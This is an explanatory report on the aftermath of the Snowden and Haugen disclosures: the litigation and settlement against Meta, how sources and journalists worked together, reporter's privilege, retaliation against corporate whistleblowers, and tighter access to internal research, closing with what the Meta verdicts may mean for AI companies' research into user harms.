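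The main obstacle in such cases is Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The plaintiff's lawyers avoided it by suing over how the companies had designed their products. Jurors heard about Meta's own experiments with safer settings, such as turning off notifications late at night. Haugen thought the damages were high because Meta had these tools and chose not to use them.

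That explanation fits the kind of evidence Haugen leaked, but it can't account for the whole verdict, because YouTube also lost and she had taken no documents from it. A plaintiff could evidently win without a famous leak from the company she was suing, at least once she had obtained its files through discovery.

Haugen also said that damages on this scale would exceed $1 trillion even if fewer than 1 percent of American children had been affected. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that each of those children would sue and win. Each plaintiff has to show that the product harmed her in particular, which is difficult because a teenager's depression may have several causes. These cases also depend on a distinction between design and content that higher courts could narrow.

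### What the $17 billion settlement requires

The states' trial against Meta opened in Oakland in August 2026. The two sides settled in the second week, after Adam Mosseri had begun testifying and with Zuckerberg due to follow. The judge approved the agreement the same day. It covered 47 states, 29 of them in the federal case and the rest with suits or claims elsewhere.

Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, so the settlement cost it about a month's revenue. It was larger than the $5 billion Meta paid the FTC after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, but that was also roughly a month's revenue at the time. Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought that very unlikely.

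The product changes may matter more. According to the Associated Press, Meta agreed to:

- put a hard cap on the time children can spend on Instagram and Facebook each day, and add pauses
- stop push notifications to them during school hours
- introduce stronger checks on users' ages
- limit harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm
- make parental controls stronger and easier to use
- restrict features that encourage comparison with others, such as "like" counts

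Hiding "like" counts may do little, since Haugen's documents show that it made little difference in Facebook's Project Daisy test. The time cap and the silent school day look more promising because they limit how long and when children use the apps, rather than changing one detail of what they see. Both work only if Meta knows which users are children, so how much the settlement achieves may depend on its age checks. Those checks also have the privacy drawbacks that the Electronic Frontier Foundation described.

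The settlement had a downside for the public too, because it ended the trial before Zuckerberg had to answer the states' questions in front of the jury.

### Were the lawsuits coming anyway?

Regulators and courts were already moving against social media companies before Haugen's documents appeared. In May 2021, 44 attorneys general asked Facebook to abandon Instagram Kids. That month, a federal appeals court also ruled that Section 230 did not protect Snapchat from a lawsuit by the parents of two young men who died in a car crash. The parents blamed a filter that displayed a user's speed. The ruling gave later plaintiffs the outline of their argument about design. In July, Instagram began making new accounts for under-16s private by default, shortly before a British code on children's data took full effect.

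These events make it likely that someone would eventually have sued Meta over harm to teenagers, but they don't show that a coalition of states was about to investigate what the company knew. The attorneys general's letter in May was about a product that did not yet exist. Their investigation began two months after the Journal's articles and concerned the same subject, and there is no sign that they had planned it earlier, so it is fair to say that Haugen caused it. The investigation led to the states' lawsuit and the settlement, although Béjar and the discovery process strengthened the case.

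Haugen also influenced the private suits. In late 2021, Matthew Bergman, a lawyer who had spent decades on asbestos cases, founded a firm for families suing social media companies, and he has credited her testimony with prompting him. These suits probably came sooner because of her, but the Snapchat ruling had already given lawyers a reason to try them. Her connection to the New Mexico verdict is the weakest, since that case relied so much on the state's own investigation.

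The SEC has announced no action against Meta over Haugen's complaints. It does not usually explain why it has not acted on a complaint, so its silence does not show that hers were wrong. The general time limit for civil penalties in such cases is five years, so the SEC has probably lost the chance to penalize Meta for most of the statements she challenged, unless Meta agreed to extend the deadline.

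State consumer protection law proved more useful than the securities law Haugen's lawyers had relied on. Both forbid misleading statements, but the states did not have to show that the truth would have mattered to a shareholder.

### Haugen's own assessment

In June 2026, two months before the settlement, Haugen told Pascual that "we may be worse off today than when I leaked the documents". She said Meta had hired many safety staff and built new systems in the first two years after her disclosure. Elon Musk then bought Twitter and dismissed much of its safety and moderation team. She argued that other companies saw nothing happen to him and made their own cuts. She also complained that European regulators had not fully used their powers under the Digital Services Act.

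Her account is more convincing on moderation in general than on the protection of teenagers. Meta ended its American fact-checking program and relaxed its rules on hateful speech in January 2025. But it had introduced special accounts for teenagers only four months earlier, and the 2026 settlement requires it to add further protections. Child safety experts and some former employees regard Meta's existing protections as mostly for show, so it is hard to tell how much safer teenagers have become.

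Haugen sounded more hopeful in an October interview prompted by *The Social Reckoning*, Aaron Sorkin's film about her disclosure. "We have the ability to change a lot of things," she told Cadwalladr (2026) in *‘We have a $1tn company acting desperate’*.

Haugen expects AI companies to be held accountable sooner than social media companies were. Families brought wrongful-death suits against OpenAI within about three years of ChatGPT's release, while Instagram, by her estimate, went nearly 15 years without serious legal consequences. She is particularly worried about chatbots that act as teenagers' friends and keep them talking. The Senate committee that approved the Kids Online Safety Act in August also approved a bill requiring parental consent for minors' chatbot accounts.

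Haugen bases her hope for a federal law on the history of tobacco. She says Congress began to act only after 46 states had won against the cigarette companies. The companies settled with those states in 1998, and Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco in 2009.

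## How did journalists and sources work together in these cases?

Snowden and Haugen both relied on a press partnership, in which a source gives material to chosen journalists, who check, select, redact and publish it. Snowden handed over a huge archive and largely left the decisions about publication to the journalists. Haugen gave her material to one newspaper first, and her lawyers later supplied redacted copies to a group of its competitors. Both methods kept most bystanders' names out of print. But US reporters can promise a source less protection than many people assume, because a court can order them to name the source and investigators can often identify the source without their help.

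### How Snowden chose his reporters

In December 2012 Snowden wrote anonymously to Glenn Greenwald, a columnist for the Guardian, and sent him instructions for encrypting email, followed by a video. The journalist Peter Maass told WNYC Studios that Greenwald ignored both because he found encryption confusing and had no time for it. Snowden then tried Laura Poitras, a documentary film-maker who already encrypted her messages. According to Maass in *The Secret Breakers*, she told him that he was either taking huge risks, trying to entrap her or crazy.

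Poitras asked Barton Gellman, a former Washington Post reporter who knew the subject, whether her source seemed genuine. In *Barton Gellman*, a 2014 Frontline interview, Gellman describes how they tested the source. They compared his answers with what Gellman knew about surveillance under President Bush, and liked that he separated what he knew from what he was guessing. In the second half of May, the source gave them his name and Social Security number. They decided not to look him up because they feared the NSA would notice anyone searching for him. Gellman had expected three documents at most. He received one, about PRISM, and the next day a large archive.

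He then had to confirm that nobody had forged or altered the files and that their contents were accurate, since NSA staff make mistakes. He did find occasional errors. He couldn't show the files to his usual contacts, because anyone with a security clearance would have had to report him. Instead, he asked the people he trusted most whether they would want to know if a reporter had learnt things he wasn't supposed to know. Some said yes and others said no.

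Snowden avoided The New York Times because it had held back a story about warrantless wiretapping for more than a year at the Bush administration's request. Greenwald told Frontline that Snowden feared large news organisations would suppress or dilute his material. Jill Abramson, a former executive editor of the Times, wrote in the Columbia Journalism Review that Snowden gave the documents to the Guardian and the Post to punish her paper for the delay. The Guardian still gave the Times a large set of his files that summer.

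### Who decided what to publish

Snowden said he had evaluated every document and chosen journalists whose judgement he trusted about what to keep secret (Greenwald, MacAskill and Poitras, *Edward Snowden*, 2013). The Guardian alone had more than 58,000 files from GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, so it is hard to believe that he read each one closely. That made the journalists' judgement very important.

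A 2014 Common Dreams commentary says that Snowden played no part in choosing what to publish after he handed over the files. That is broadly right, but he had tried to set terms beforehand. Gellman wrote in the Post in June 2013 that Snowden had asked for a guarantee that the paper would publish the whole PRISM presentation within 72 hours. Gellman refused to promise what the Post would publish or when. The paper asked officials about possible harm and at first printed four of the 41 slides. Snowden also bypassed his chosen reporters when he told the South China Morning Post about NSA hacking in China.

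All these newspapers normally consulted officials before publication. An editor would describe the planned story and ask what specific harm it might do, then decide what to leave out. Officials could not veto a story. In September 2013, for example, they asked the Times and the non-profit newsroom ProPublica not to publish an article on how the NSA defeated encryption. The newsrooms removed some details and published it anyway. In December 2013, Alan Rusbridger, the Guardian's editor, told Parliament that his paper had consulted officials more than 100 times and had published 26 of the GCHQ files.

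Consultation can also help to verify a story. Before publishing evidence that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, *Der Spiegel* took it to the German government, according to Lincoln Daily News. The government examined the material and announced that Merkel had called President Obama to demand an explanation. Readers then had more reason to take the evidence seriously than they would have had from the magazine's report alone.

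### The Guardian's hard drives

In Britain, the government went from consultation to threatening legal action. Jeremy Heywood, the country's most senior civil servant, told Guardian editor Alan Rusbridger to stop publishing the material, saying, "We can do this nicely or we can go to law," according to Poynter's *Watch The Guardian destroy hard drives with Snowden files* (2014). The government could have asked a judge for prior restraint, an order forbidding publication in advance. In an account quoted in Reason's *U.K. Intelligence Destroyed Newspaper's Hard Drives, Says The Guardian's Editor*, Rusbridger pointed out that such orders are nearly impossible to obtain in the United States.

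In July 2013, three Guardian staff members used angle grinders and drills to destroy computers holding Snowden's files in the newspaper's basement while two GCHQ technicians watched. DW's *Muzzling the press* reported that copies remained in Brazil and the United States, and that the Guardian's editor, Alan Rusbridger, called the exercise a "peculiarly pointless piece of symbolism". The Guardian was already editing most of its NSA stories in New York. It then shared the GCHQ files with the New York Times and ProPublica so that American law would protect the reporting.

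Officials had argued that a foreign government could steal the files from a newspaper, and they had some reason to worry. In August, police at Heathrow airport stopped Greenwald's partner, David Miranda, who was carrying encrypted files from Poitras to Greenwald. A British official told a court that Miranda also had a piece of paper with the password to one of the files. But destroying one set of computers did not secure the other copies.

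Snowden wanted to involve reporters in several countries. He told the Columbia Journalism Review in 2015 that he hoped this would complicate the legal situation enough for journalists to publish faster than governments could stop them. Having more copies of the documents made the story harder to suppress, but it also gave spies more places to look for them.

### Haugen, the Journal and the consortium

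Jeff Horwitz, who covered Facebook for The Wall Street Journal, contacted Haugen in late 2020. They met that December on a hiking trail near Oakland and kept in touch while she copied documents over the following months. Snowden had avoided working this way. He thought that reporters who asked him for particular documents while he was still at the NSA would damage their independence and put themselves at legal risk.

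In 2001 the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call but had played no part in recording it. A reporter is legally well protected when asking an employee what a company knows, but much less so when telling the employee to copy a certain file.

The Journal began its series on September 13, 2021. Haugen's lawyers at Whistleblower Aid dealt with the SEC and Congress, while Bill Burton, a former spokesman in the Obama White House, helped run her publicity. In October her team widened the partnership to 17 US news organisations that normally compete, and to others in Europe, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The group included the Associated Press, *Le Monde* and Fox Business, The Information noted.

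These newsrooms worked from the copies prepared for Congress. Haugen's lawyers had removed the names of Facebook users and lower-level employees, according to an Associated Press explainer carried by Udayavani. The partners agreed to an embargo, promising not to publish before 7 a.m. New York time on Monday, October 25. The date was meant to give them time to study the documents and Facebook time to respond, according to The Columbian.

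The agreement collapsed the Friday before. The Journal, which was publishing on its own schedule, ran another story. A Times reporter said this released the partners from the embargo for a few of the documents. The Times and NBC News published, and others soon followed. Frank Bajak of the Associated Press wrote that the members who broke the embargo had "some explaining to do", according to Mediaite's *Ben Smith Shares Slack Conversation Revealing Chaos Over Facebook Papers Collaboration*. The quarrel probably mattered more to the reporters than to readers, but it shows that a source cannot count on competing outlets to keep to a timetable.

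The technology site Gizmodo later set out to publish the papers themselves. It recruited outside academics to help check them for private information and released the first batch in April 2022. Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab also built a searchable archive for researchers.

### Comparing the two arrangements

| | Snowden | Haugen |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the documents | Poitras, Greenwald and Gellman, then several newsrooms | Haugen's lawyers, the Journal, the SEC and Congress; the consortium had redacted copies |
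| Who redacted them | The journalists | Her lawyers first, then the journalists |
| How long new stories ran | Almost six years | Mostly a few months, with documents following from 2022 |
| The source's legal cover | None for giving classified files to the press | Protection for reports to the SEC, but less certain for giving files to the press |

Central redaction was safer because one team could apply the same rule to every page. With Snowden's files, each newsroom had to do its own redactions, and in January 2014 the Times posted a slide on which readers could recover the blacked-out text, including an NSA employee's name. The drawback of Haugen's approach was that her team also decided which publications got access. The Fine Print reported that publications outside the United States were still trying to get access after the embargo had ended, even though the disclosure accused Facebook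 of neglecting other countries.

The slower release of Snowden's documents kept surveillance in the news while Congress debated the phone program. The Intercept, which Greenwald and Poitras helped found in 2014, published its last batch of an internal NSA newsletter in May 2019. Haugen's team concentrated its releases in a few weeks when Congress was already holding hearings. Either approach can make sense, but a source who hands over everything at once, as Snowden did, gives up most control over the timing.

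WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents in bulk, started with a similar partnership. In November 2010 the Guardian, the Times, *Der Spiegel*, *Le Monde* and *El País* began publishing redacted US diplomatic cables. WikiLeaks had supplied the cables to all of them except the Times, which got its copy from the Guardian. An encrypted copy of the full set was circulating online, and a book by two Guardian journalists printed the password, which they said they had believed was temporary. Anyone with the file and the password could now read the full cables, so the redactions no longer protected the people named in them. In September 2011 WikiLeaks released all 251,287 cables without redactions, arguing that the material was already accessible. Its former partners jointly condemned the decision. An Ethiopian journalist named in a cable fled his country after officials questioned him about it.

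### Criticisms of the partnerships

The spy novelist Jeremy Duns has sharply criticized the Snowden reporting. In *Some thoughts on the reporting of PRISM*, he complains that newspapers printed too little of the PRISM presentation for readers to understand its context. In *'Make Them A Little Bit Angry'*, he accuses reporters of confirmation bias and of exposing some Western secrets needlessly. His complaints about publishing too little and too much are compatible, since a newspaper can leave out needed context and still reveal secrets it should have withheld.

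The argument for publishing more of the documents at the start has some support. The early stories wrongly suggested that the NSA could directly access companies' servers, and slides that the Post published three weeks later showed that the FBI acted as an intermediary between the companies and the NSA. Readers might have caught the error sooner if they had seen those slides at the start. But Greenwald always said that some of the material would stay unpublished, according to BuzzFeed News' *Greenwald*, and WikiLeaks' experience is a good argument for withholding some of it. Snowden adds that partial publication pushed the government into releasing court orders that neither he nor the reporters had.

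In *Conspiracies, Conflicts and Evaluations*, Duns also sees a conflict of interest, because Greenwald and Poitras sat on the board of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, a US advocacy group, and Snowden joined it in February 2014. Newspapers should disclose a connection like that. It does less to discredit the stories, because newsrooms without that connection reported from the same files and the government confirmed the main programs.

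Exclusives can also delay outside scrutiny. The Journal reported on Instagram's teen research on September 14, but outsiders could not examine the slides until Facebook published two of the decks on September 29. Until then, independent researchers could not see how few girls had answered the question about body image. Facebook could have ended the delay at any time by publishing the slides. Without exclusives, few newspapers would spend months on complicated documents, because their rivals could publish the same day.

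Newspapers may also ignore a story that a rival broke. Snowden complained that other London papers preferred printing the government's denials to following up the Guardian's reporting. A consortium solves this by giving each outlet a share of the story, but it can produce too much coverage at once. The Columbia Journalism Review wrote that Haugen's embargo and hand-picked outlets seemed almost designed to create a feeding frenzy. Facebook called the coverage an orchestrated campaign built on a curated selection of its documents. Journalists replied that the company regularly imposes embargoes itself. This answers the complaint about embargoes, but only wider access to the documents could settle the one about selection.

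Outsiders have had more access to the Facebook papers than to Snowden's archive. The Intercept invited outside journalists to work on Snowden's files in 2016, beginning with *Le Monde*, but closed its research operation in 2019 to save money. Most of the archive remains unpublished, so only a few people can judge whether the reporters chose fairly what to publish. Releasing it all would be reckless, but a newsroom could still let a few independent researchers see the material under strict conditions, which would answer much of the criticism.

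### What a reporter can promise

Reporters can promise to keep a source's name secret, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that a source may sue a newspaper that breaks such a promise. Gellman told Snowden that he would not share Snowden's name even with his own editors. Reporters can also discuss redactions or agree on a publication date, but they should not promise how the story will read or what effect it will have.

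Snowden accepted that reporters owe their sources no allegiance, but he thought they took more care over officials' safety than over his. He said that one journalist, without warning him, published details of communication methods he was still using, and he had to change them at once.

A reporter can expose a source while trying to verify a leaked document. In 2017 a reporter for The Intercept sent the government a copy of a leaked NSA report to check that it was real. Investigators saw creases suggesting that someone had printed it and carried it out by hand. Only six people had printed the report, and one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed The Intercept from her work computer. The reporter could have described the contents instead of sharing an image of the pages.

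### When a court wants the source's name

Reporter's privilege is a legal right to refuse to identify a confidential source. In 1972 the Supreme Court declined to recognise this right under the First Amendment for reporters called before a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring federal criminal charges. Lower courts have recognised a limited privilege in civil cases, but a determined litigant can overcome it.

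In 2017 Catherine Herridge reported for Fox News on an FBI investigation of Yanping Chen, the founder of an online university, whom prosecutors had decided not to charge. Fox also published photographs that the FBI had seized from Chen's home. Chen sued the government for violating her privacy and demanded that Herridge name her source. In September 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for Chen in *Yanping Chen v. FBI* (Katsas, 2025). Under the test the court applied, a reporter must testify if the information is crucial to the case and the litigant has exhausted every reasonable alternative. Chen had already questioned 18 current and former government employees under oath and collected statements from 22.

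The court refused to weigh the public value of the reporting against Chen's claim, which might be worth as little as $1,000. Herridge faces a fine of $800 a day for refusing to comply. She paid $14,400 before a judge suspended the fine in August 2026 while she asks the Supreme Court to hear her case. The Supreme Court could decide whether to do so as early as December, according to *Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources* (Stern, 2026). Stern, the Freedom of the Press Foundation's director of advocacy, argues that one person's compensation should not outweigh the confidentiality on which investigative reporting depends. Chen also has a strong case, because a broader privilege would protect the officials who may have broken the law to embarrass her. But the present test is flawed, because it would treat a source who had exposed a crime the same way as those officials.

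Sources inside companies may be better protected, because a company that sues over a leak often relies on state law, and nearly every state gives reporters some protection from having to name their sources. In 2006 a California appeals court stopped Apple from forcing websites to reveal who had told them about an unreleased product. However, the protection varies widely between states, and a company can search its own computers for the source without involving a reporter.

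Reporters have the least protection in criminal leak investigations. In 2013 a federal appeals court ordered New York Times reporter James Risen to testify about a CIA source, and 13 of its 14 judges then voted against rehearing the case (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Court rejects James Risen request for rehearing*). Prosecutors eventually decided not to call Risen, but they still convicted Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer, relying heavily on records of his calls and emails with Risen.

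For a few years, Justice Department policy barred most demands for reporters' records in leak cases. The Department of Justice (2025) withdrew those limits, saying they had "unduly hindered" its efforts to subpoena journalists who worked with federal employees to leak protected material. CBS News' *Justice Department rescinds policy against seizing journalists' records in leak investigations* reported that the new policy is not limited to classified information.

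The department has since pursued several reporters. In July 2026 it withdrew subpoenas to three Times reporters after admitting legal errors (Sisak, Tucker and Neumeister, 2026, *Government withdraws subpoenas of 3 reporters for The New York Times*). It is still pursuing Matthew Cole, a freelancer who helped report the Times story about a failed US military operation in North Korea. In July a magistrate judge recommended that Cole be required to comply, and a district judge scheduled a hearing for November 19 (Freedom of the Press Foundation, *Trump administration targets yet another journalist’s sources*). The case is in Virginia, where the ruling against Risen is binding.

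The department demanded Cole's phone records from AT&T three months before it subpoenaed him, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *NY Times reporter has phone records targeted in ongoing leak investigation*. Even a reporter willing to go to jail cannot stop a phone company from handing over a list of calls. The PRESS Act, a bill that nearly passed in 2024, would restrict demands to phone and internet companies as well as to journalists. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *New Congress must prioritize press freedom* urges the Congress that meets in January to pass it.

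## How did agencies and companies treat insiders afterwards?

Snowden's prosecution is unusual, and employees who expose a company are much more likely to lose their jobs than to be prosecuted. Many later find comparable work, although Meta has pursued one former director over a contract for almost two years. After leaks, the National Security Agency and Meta both set out to limit which staff could see sensitive material. There is less evidence that disclosure makes companies stop studying the harm they cause, but the 2026 verdicts against Meta gave AI companies a reason to consider stopping.

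### What speaking out costs

The best-known figures come from Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), who examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* They started from shareholder lawsuits, discarded the weak ones and read roughly 800 news articles per case to find out who first brought each fraud to light. The company itself did so in 64 cases. Employees exposed 26 of the other 152, or 17 percent, more than auditors (10 percent) or the SEC (7 percent).

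In 17 cases the employee's name became public. In 14 of these, or 82 percent, the person lost their job, quit under duress or ended up with much reduced responsibilities. That figure, which people often quote as the rate of retaliation, includes some odd cases. One of the 14 was a HealthSouth vice president who received a 27-month prison sentence. Another was a chief executive who resigned after forcing his company to reveal its problems and became chief executive of another company within a year. On the other hand, whistleblowers in another ten cases stayed anonymous, many of them probably because they expected retaliation.

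Journalists did better than insiders. Of the 17 who broke a fraud story, three had a better job a year later and none had a worse one, while 12 percent of comparable colleagues had moved to a worse one. These are small numbers, but when an insider works with a journalist, the insider appears to take more of the risk.

In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos studied a much larger group, up to 1,168 people who had sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue companies that defraud the US government and keep a share of the money recovered. Whistleblowers reported being fired in more than a third of cases and harassed in about 16 percent. Only 21 percent of cases involved no retaliation. The accused firm opened an internal investigation in 6 percent.

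The long-term results were less bleak. Dey and her co-authors found 89 of the whistleblowers on a professional networking site. On average they had found a new job in about a year, and for 52 percent it was at least as good as the old one. Someone whose career has collapsed may be less likely to keep a profile up to date, so these figures could be too favourable. The researchers therefore also used public records to compare whistleblowers with colleagues in similar jobs. The whistleblowers' annual income was 7 to 9 percent lower, even ten years after the lawsuit. That estimate is rough because it relies on the median income of each person's neighbourhood. Most of the loss fell on rank-and-file employees, and managers lost little.

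Both studies find that retaliation is common, but the newer one gives stronger evidence that people recover. Neither covers people who warned about an unsafe product. Someone who exposes fraud against the government may receive a large reward, which seems to matter a great deal. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, and 14 percent elsewhere. A Facebook researcher who worried about teenagers could not have sued under the law that offers these rewards, because the government had lost no money.

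Yaël Eisenstat, who once led Facebook's work on election integrity, wrote in 2019 that the company let political operatives use its advertising tools to mislead voters. She says her career then stalled for years, according to HR Grapevine's *Whistleblowers blow whistle on consequences of whistleblowing* (2025). Meta said it had designed the policies to avoid censoring political speech.

Even employees who never disclose anything may lose wages. Cho, Rhee and Kretschmer (2025), in *Protected but Punished?*, found that companies with a history of misconduct may cut wages when legal protection for whistleblowers improves. They link the wage cuts largely to secrecy terms such as non-disclosure agreements.

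### The order against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Facebook fired Sarah Wynn-Williams, its director of global public policy, in August 2017. In her memoir, *Careless People*, published in March 2025, she alleges sexual harassment and accuses Facebook of aiming beauty advertisements at vulnerable teenage girls. Meta called the book "false and defamatory" and, according to Particle News, says it fired her for poor performance and toxic behaviour.

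Meta relied on Wynn-Williams's 2017 severance agreement rather than suing for defamation, which would have required it to show that her book was false. The agreement contained a non-disparagement clause and required disputes to go to a private arbitrator instead of a judge. On March 12, 2025, an emergency arbitrator barred her from promoting the book (Atkins, 2025, *Meta Blocks Ex-Exec From Promoting Tell-All Memoir*). The order also forbids "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta, and her lawyers say it applies even if what she says is true. Wynn-Williams did not attend the hearing, and she says Meta sent the notice to an email address she had not used in years.

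The arbitrator could not stop publication, because the publisher had not signed the agreement, and the book reached number one on the New York Times bestseller list. But according to PPC Land, Meta is seeking $50,000 from Wynn-Williams for each breach of the clause. Meta also interprets the order broadly. After she sat silently through a panel at a literary festival in Wales in May 2026, Meta asked the arbitrator to penalise her for appearing beside its critics.

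Wynn-Williams sued Meta in June 2026 to overturn the order. Her law firm, Selendy Gay, asked for an immediate injunction, according to its announcement, *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026). At a hearing in August, Meta replied that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*.

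This argument is serious because courts generally enforce contracts that adults have signed and been paid for, and Sophie Zhang kept her freedom to speak by turning down about $64,000. But Wynn-Williams says she had no reasonable choice because her health insurance depended on signing and she had nearly died after childbirth the year before. She also points out that Meta's board told shareholders in 2022 that the company did not require non-disparagement clauses that would stop staff from discussing workplace conduct.

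The order has not cut her off from officials entirely. She had sent the SEC a 78-page report in 2024, and she testified to the Senate four weeks after the arbitrator ruled. However, the arbitrator said she could not have informal discussions with legislators in the United States or Europe. This could be a significant restriction, because hearings often begin with private conversations, as Frances Haugen's did. The order was still in force on December 4, 2026, according to *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026).

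### WhatsApp security and virtual reality

Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, which Meta owns, sued the company in September 2025. He alleges that about 1,500 engineers could access users' personal data, such as contact details and profile photographs, without leaving a record. He says he warned Mark Zuckerberg and the head of WhatsApp, and that managers retaliated with bad reviews before Meta dismissed him in February 2025. Baig argues that the security failures broke the privacy order the FTC imposed on the company after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Christopher Wylie could also point to a rule that already bound the company, but Zhang could not.

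Meta says it dismissed Baig for poor performance and that he is misrepresenting his former team's work. The Labor Department agency that first examines such complaints rejected his retaliation claim. That counts in Meta's favour, but the law lets a whistleblower start the claim again in federal court, and no jury has ruled on Baig's.

Meta cited poor performance as a reason for dismissing Zhang, Wynn-Williams and Baig. An outsider can't tell much from this, because a manager who wanted to punish someone would give the same reason as a manager with a real complaint. Staff who spend their time on problems outside their job, as Zhang did, may well neglect the job itself.

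Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, former virtual-reality researchers at Meta, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company's lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked research that might reveal harm to children using its headsets. They belonged to a group of current and former employees who gave documents to Congress with help from Whistleblower Aid, the organisation that had represented Haugen. In their most serious example, a teenager in Germany told researchers that adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten, in virtual reality. Sattizahn said his manager ordered the team to delete the recording and notes.

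Meta said the researchers had used a few examples to build a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, but that number doesn't show what the lawyers removed from the studies. Meta also said that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. That might explain why it deleted the recording, but it could still have kept a note of the incident without identifying the boy.

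Congress has not passed a law in response, but a lawsuit by the District of Columbia gives the researchers some support. In October 2025 the trial judge found that Meta's lawyers had advised staff to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers that could create liability, and ordered the company to hand over some of their communications. Meta said these were routine legal discussions and that nobody had destroyed any findings. In July 2026 the District's highest court let the orders stand, as Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row* reported. It held only that Meta had no "clear and indisputable" right to have them cancelled, and did not rule that the lawyers had done anything wrong.

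Just before the states' trial in August 2026, Meta also asked the judge to bar a whistleblower from testifying, to penalize the states for allegedly failing to preserve evidence. The judge refused and called the request a "Hail Mary attempt to eliminate a strong witness", according to Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial*.

### Tighter access at the intelligence agencies

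Snowden had worked as a systems administrator, which gave him access to many files unrelated to his duties. After June 2013 the NSA began to require two people for some sensitive tasks, such as copying data onto removable drives. It also announced plans to replace most of its administrators with automated systems. Agencies across the government kept closer records of who opened which files and moved towards checking people with security clearances continuously instead of every few years. A 2014 directive barred intelligence staff from discussing intelligence matters with journalists without permission, even when the information was unclassified.

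In October 2011, after Chelsea Manning gave US diplomatic cables to WikiLeaks, President Obama ordered agencies to set up programs against insider threats. Snowden's disclosures sped up this effort.

The NSA was slow to implement the new controls. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not fully enforced its two-person rule or effectively reduced the number of people with special access. That August the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another Booz Allen contractor, who had been taking classified material home for about two decades.

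Restricting access also has a drawback for security. The government had decided that its agencies should share more after the CIA failed to tell the FBI about one of the September 11 hijackers, and every limit on who may open a file makes sharing harder. For a potential whistleblower, the changes made copying documents riskier without making an official complaint more likely to succeed.

### Who can see Meta's research

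In October 2021, weeks after the Journal published research that Haugen had found on an internal message board, Facebook made some of its discussion groups on safety and elections private. Soon afterwards, according to documents the virtual-reality researchers gave Congress, Facebook's lawyers suggested that staff involve lawyers in sensitive studies, so that legal privilege might keep the results out of court. They also suggested avoiding words such as "illegal".

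CNBC reported that Meta began clamping down on its research teams after Haugen became a prominent whistleblower (Vanian, 2026, *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*). Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both March 2026 trials, said the teams had once worked with relative freedom but no longer seemed to (TechDefused, *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms*).

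Meta had some reason to restrict access to its research, because the slide headline about girls' body image had spread worldwide without the researchers' warnings about small samples. But with narrower access, an engineer who designs a feature may no longer see the study showing that it upsets people.

Jurors in March also heard about a halted study on using Facebook less, apparently Project Mercury, which critics often cite as proof that Meta buries bad news. The study dates from 2020, before Haugen had given anyone a document, so even if Meta stopped it because it disliked the results, its halting is poor evidence that leaks led the company to bury research.

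### Do leaks teach companies not to look?

Some people argue that disclosures like Haugen's do harm in the long run by discouraging companies from studying their users' problems. Such research creates documents that a leaker can copy and a jury can read, and a company can avoid that risk by not doing the research. On this view, Facebook's competitors will have seen the company punished for employing researchers.

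Court cases have strengthened the incentive. The states and families suing Meta used the company's own surveys and experiments to show what it knew. However, they obtained much of this material through discovery, so a company with no whistleblowers would face almost the same risk. It would be unfair to blame the incentive mainly on whistleblowers.

Meta also kept measuring harm after 2021. In 2023 it found that an Instagram feature had recommended adult groomers to nearly 2 million minors in three months, and that 22 percent of those recommendations led to a follow request, according to Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube's Design in Harm*. A company needs figures like these to run its products, and it can't fix a recommendation system without knowing whom it recommends. So Meta seems to have responded more by controlling who sees its research and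 how staff write it up than by giving up research. Studies that serve no business purpose, such as an experiment on whether people are happier without Facebook, are probably easier to drop.

The gap between what companies know and what they publish is better documented. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, compared the yearly risk reports that Meta and TikTok published under the EU's Digital Services Act with internal documents released in American lawsuits. The official reports listed safety tools but gave no figures on whether they worked. The internal documents did:

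- Fewer than 2 percent of minors used many of the main tools, such as screen-time limits and reminders to take a break.
- Meta correctly predicted that 99 percent of teenagers would not turn on an optional reminder.
- TikTok's leaders at first required that new screen-time tools cut use of the app by no more than 5 percent.

The comparison is limited because the lawsuits had released only some of the documents. Many came from the plaintiffs' filings and expert reports, and the plaintiffs had an incentive to choose the most damaging ones. American data may also not match European use, and some figures may describe older versions of the tools. But the third finding does not depend on how representative the documents are. A company that caps how well a safety tool may work already knows how to measure its effect, so TikTok could have given regulators those results.

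AI companies now face the same choice. Vanian notes that OpenAI and Anthropic hired many researchers to study how AI affects its users and publish the results, and must decide whether to keep funding that work or suppress it. They may face more legal risk than Meta did. Olson (2026) points out in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* that AI companies lack the legal protections that shielded web platforms for decades. A chatbot writes its own answers, so its maker will find it harder to argue that harmful words are someone else's.

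So far this is a prediction about AI companies' incentives, and neither article shows that a company has dropped a study because of the verdicts. But a company could leave existing gaps in research open without cancelling any studies. Kate Blocker, a researcher quoted by TechDefused, said that AI companies study how their models behave but that there is far too little work on how chatbots affect children's development.

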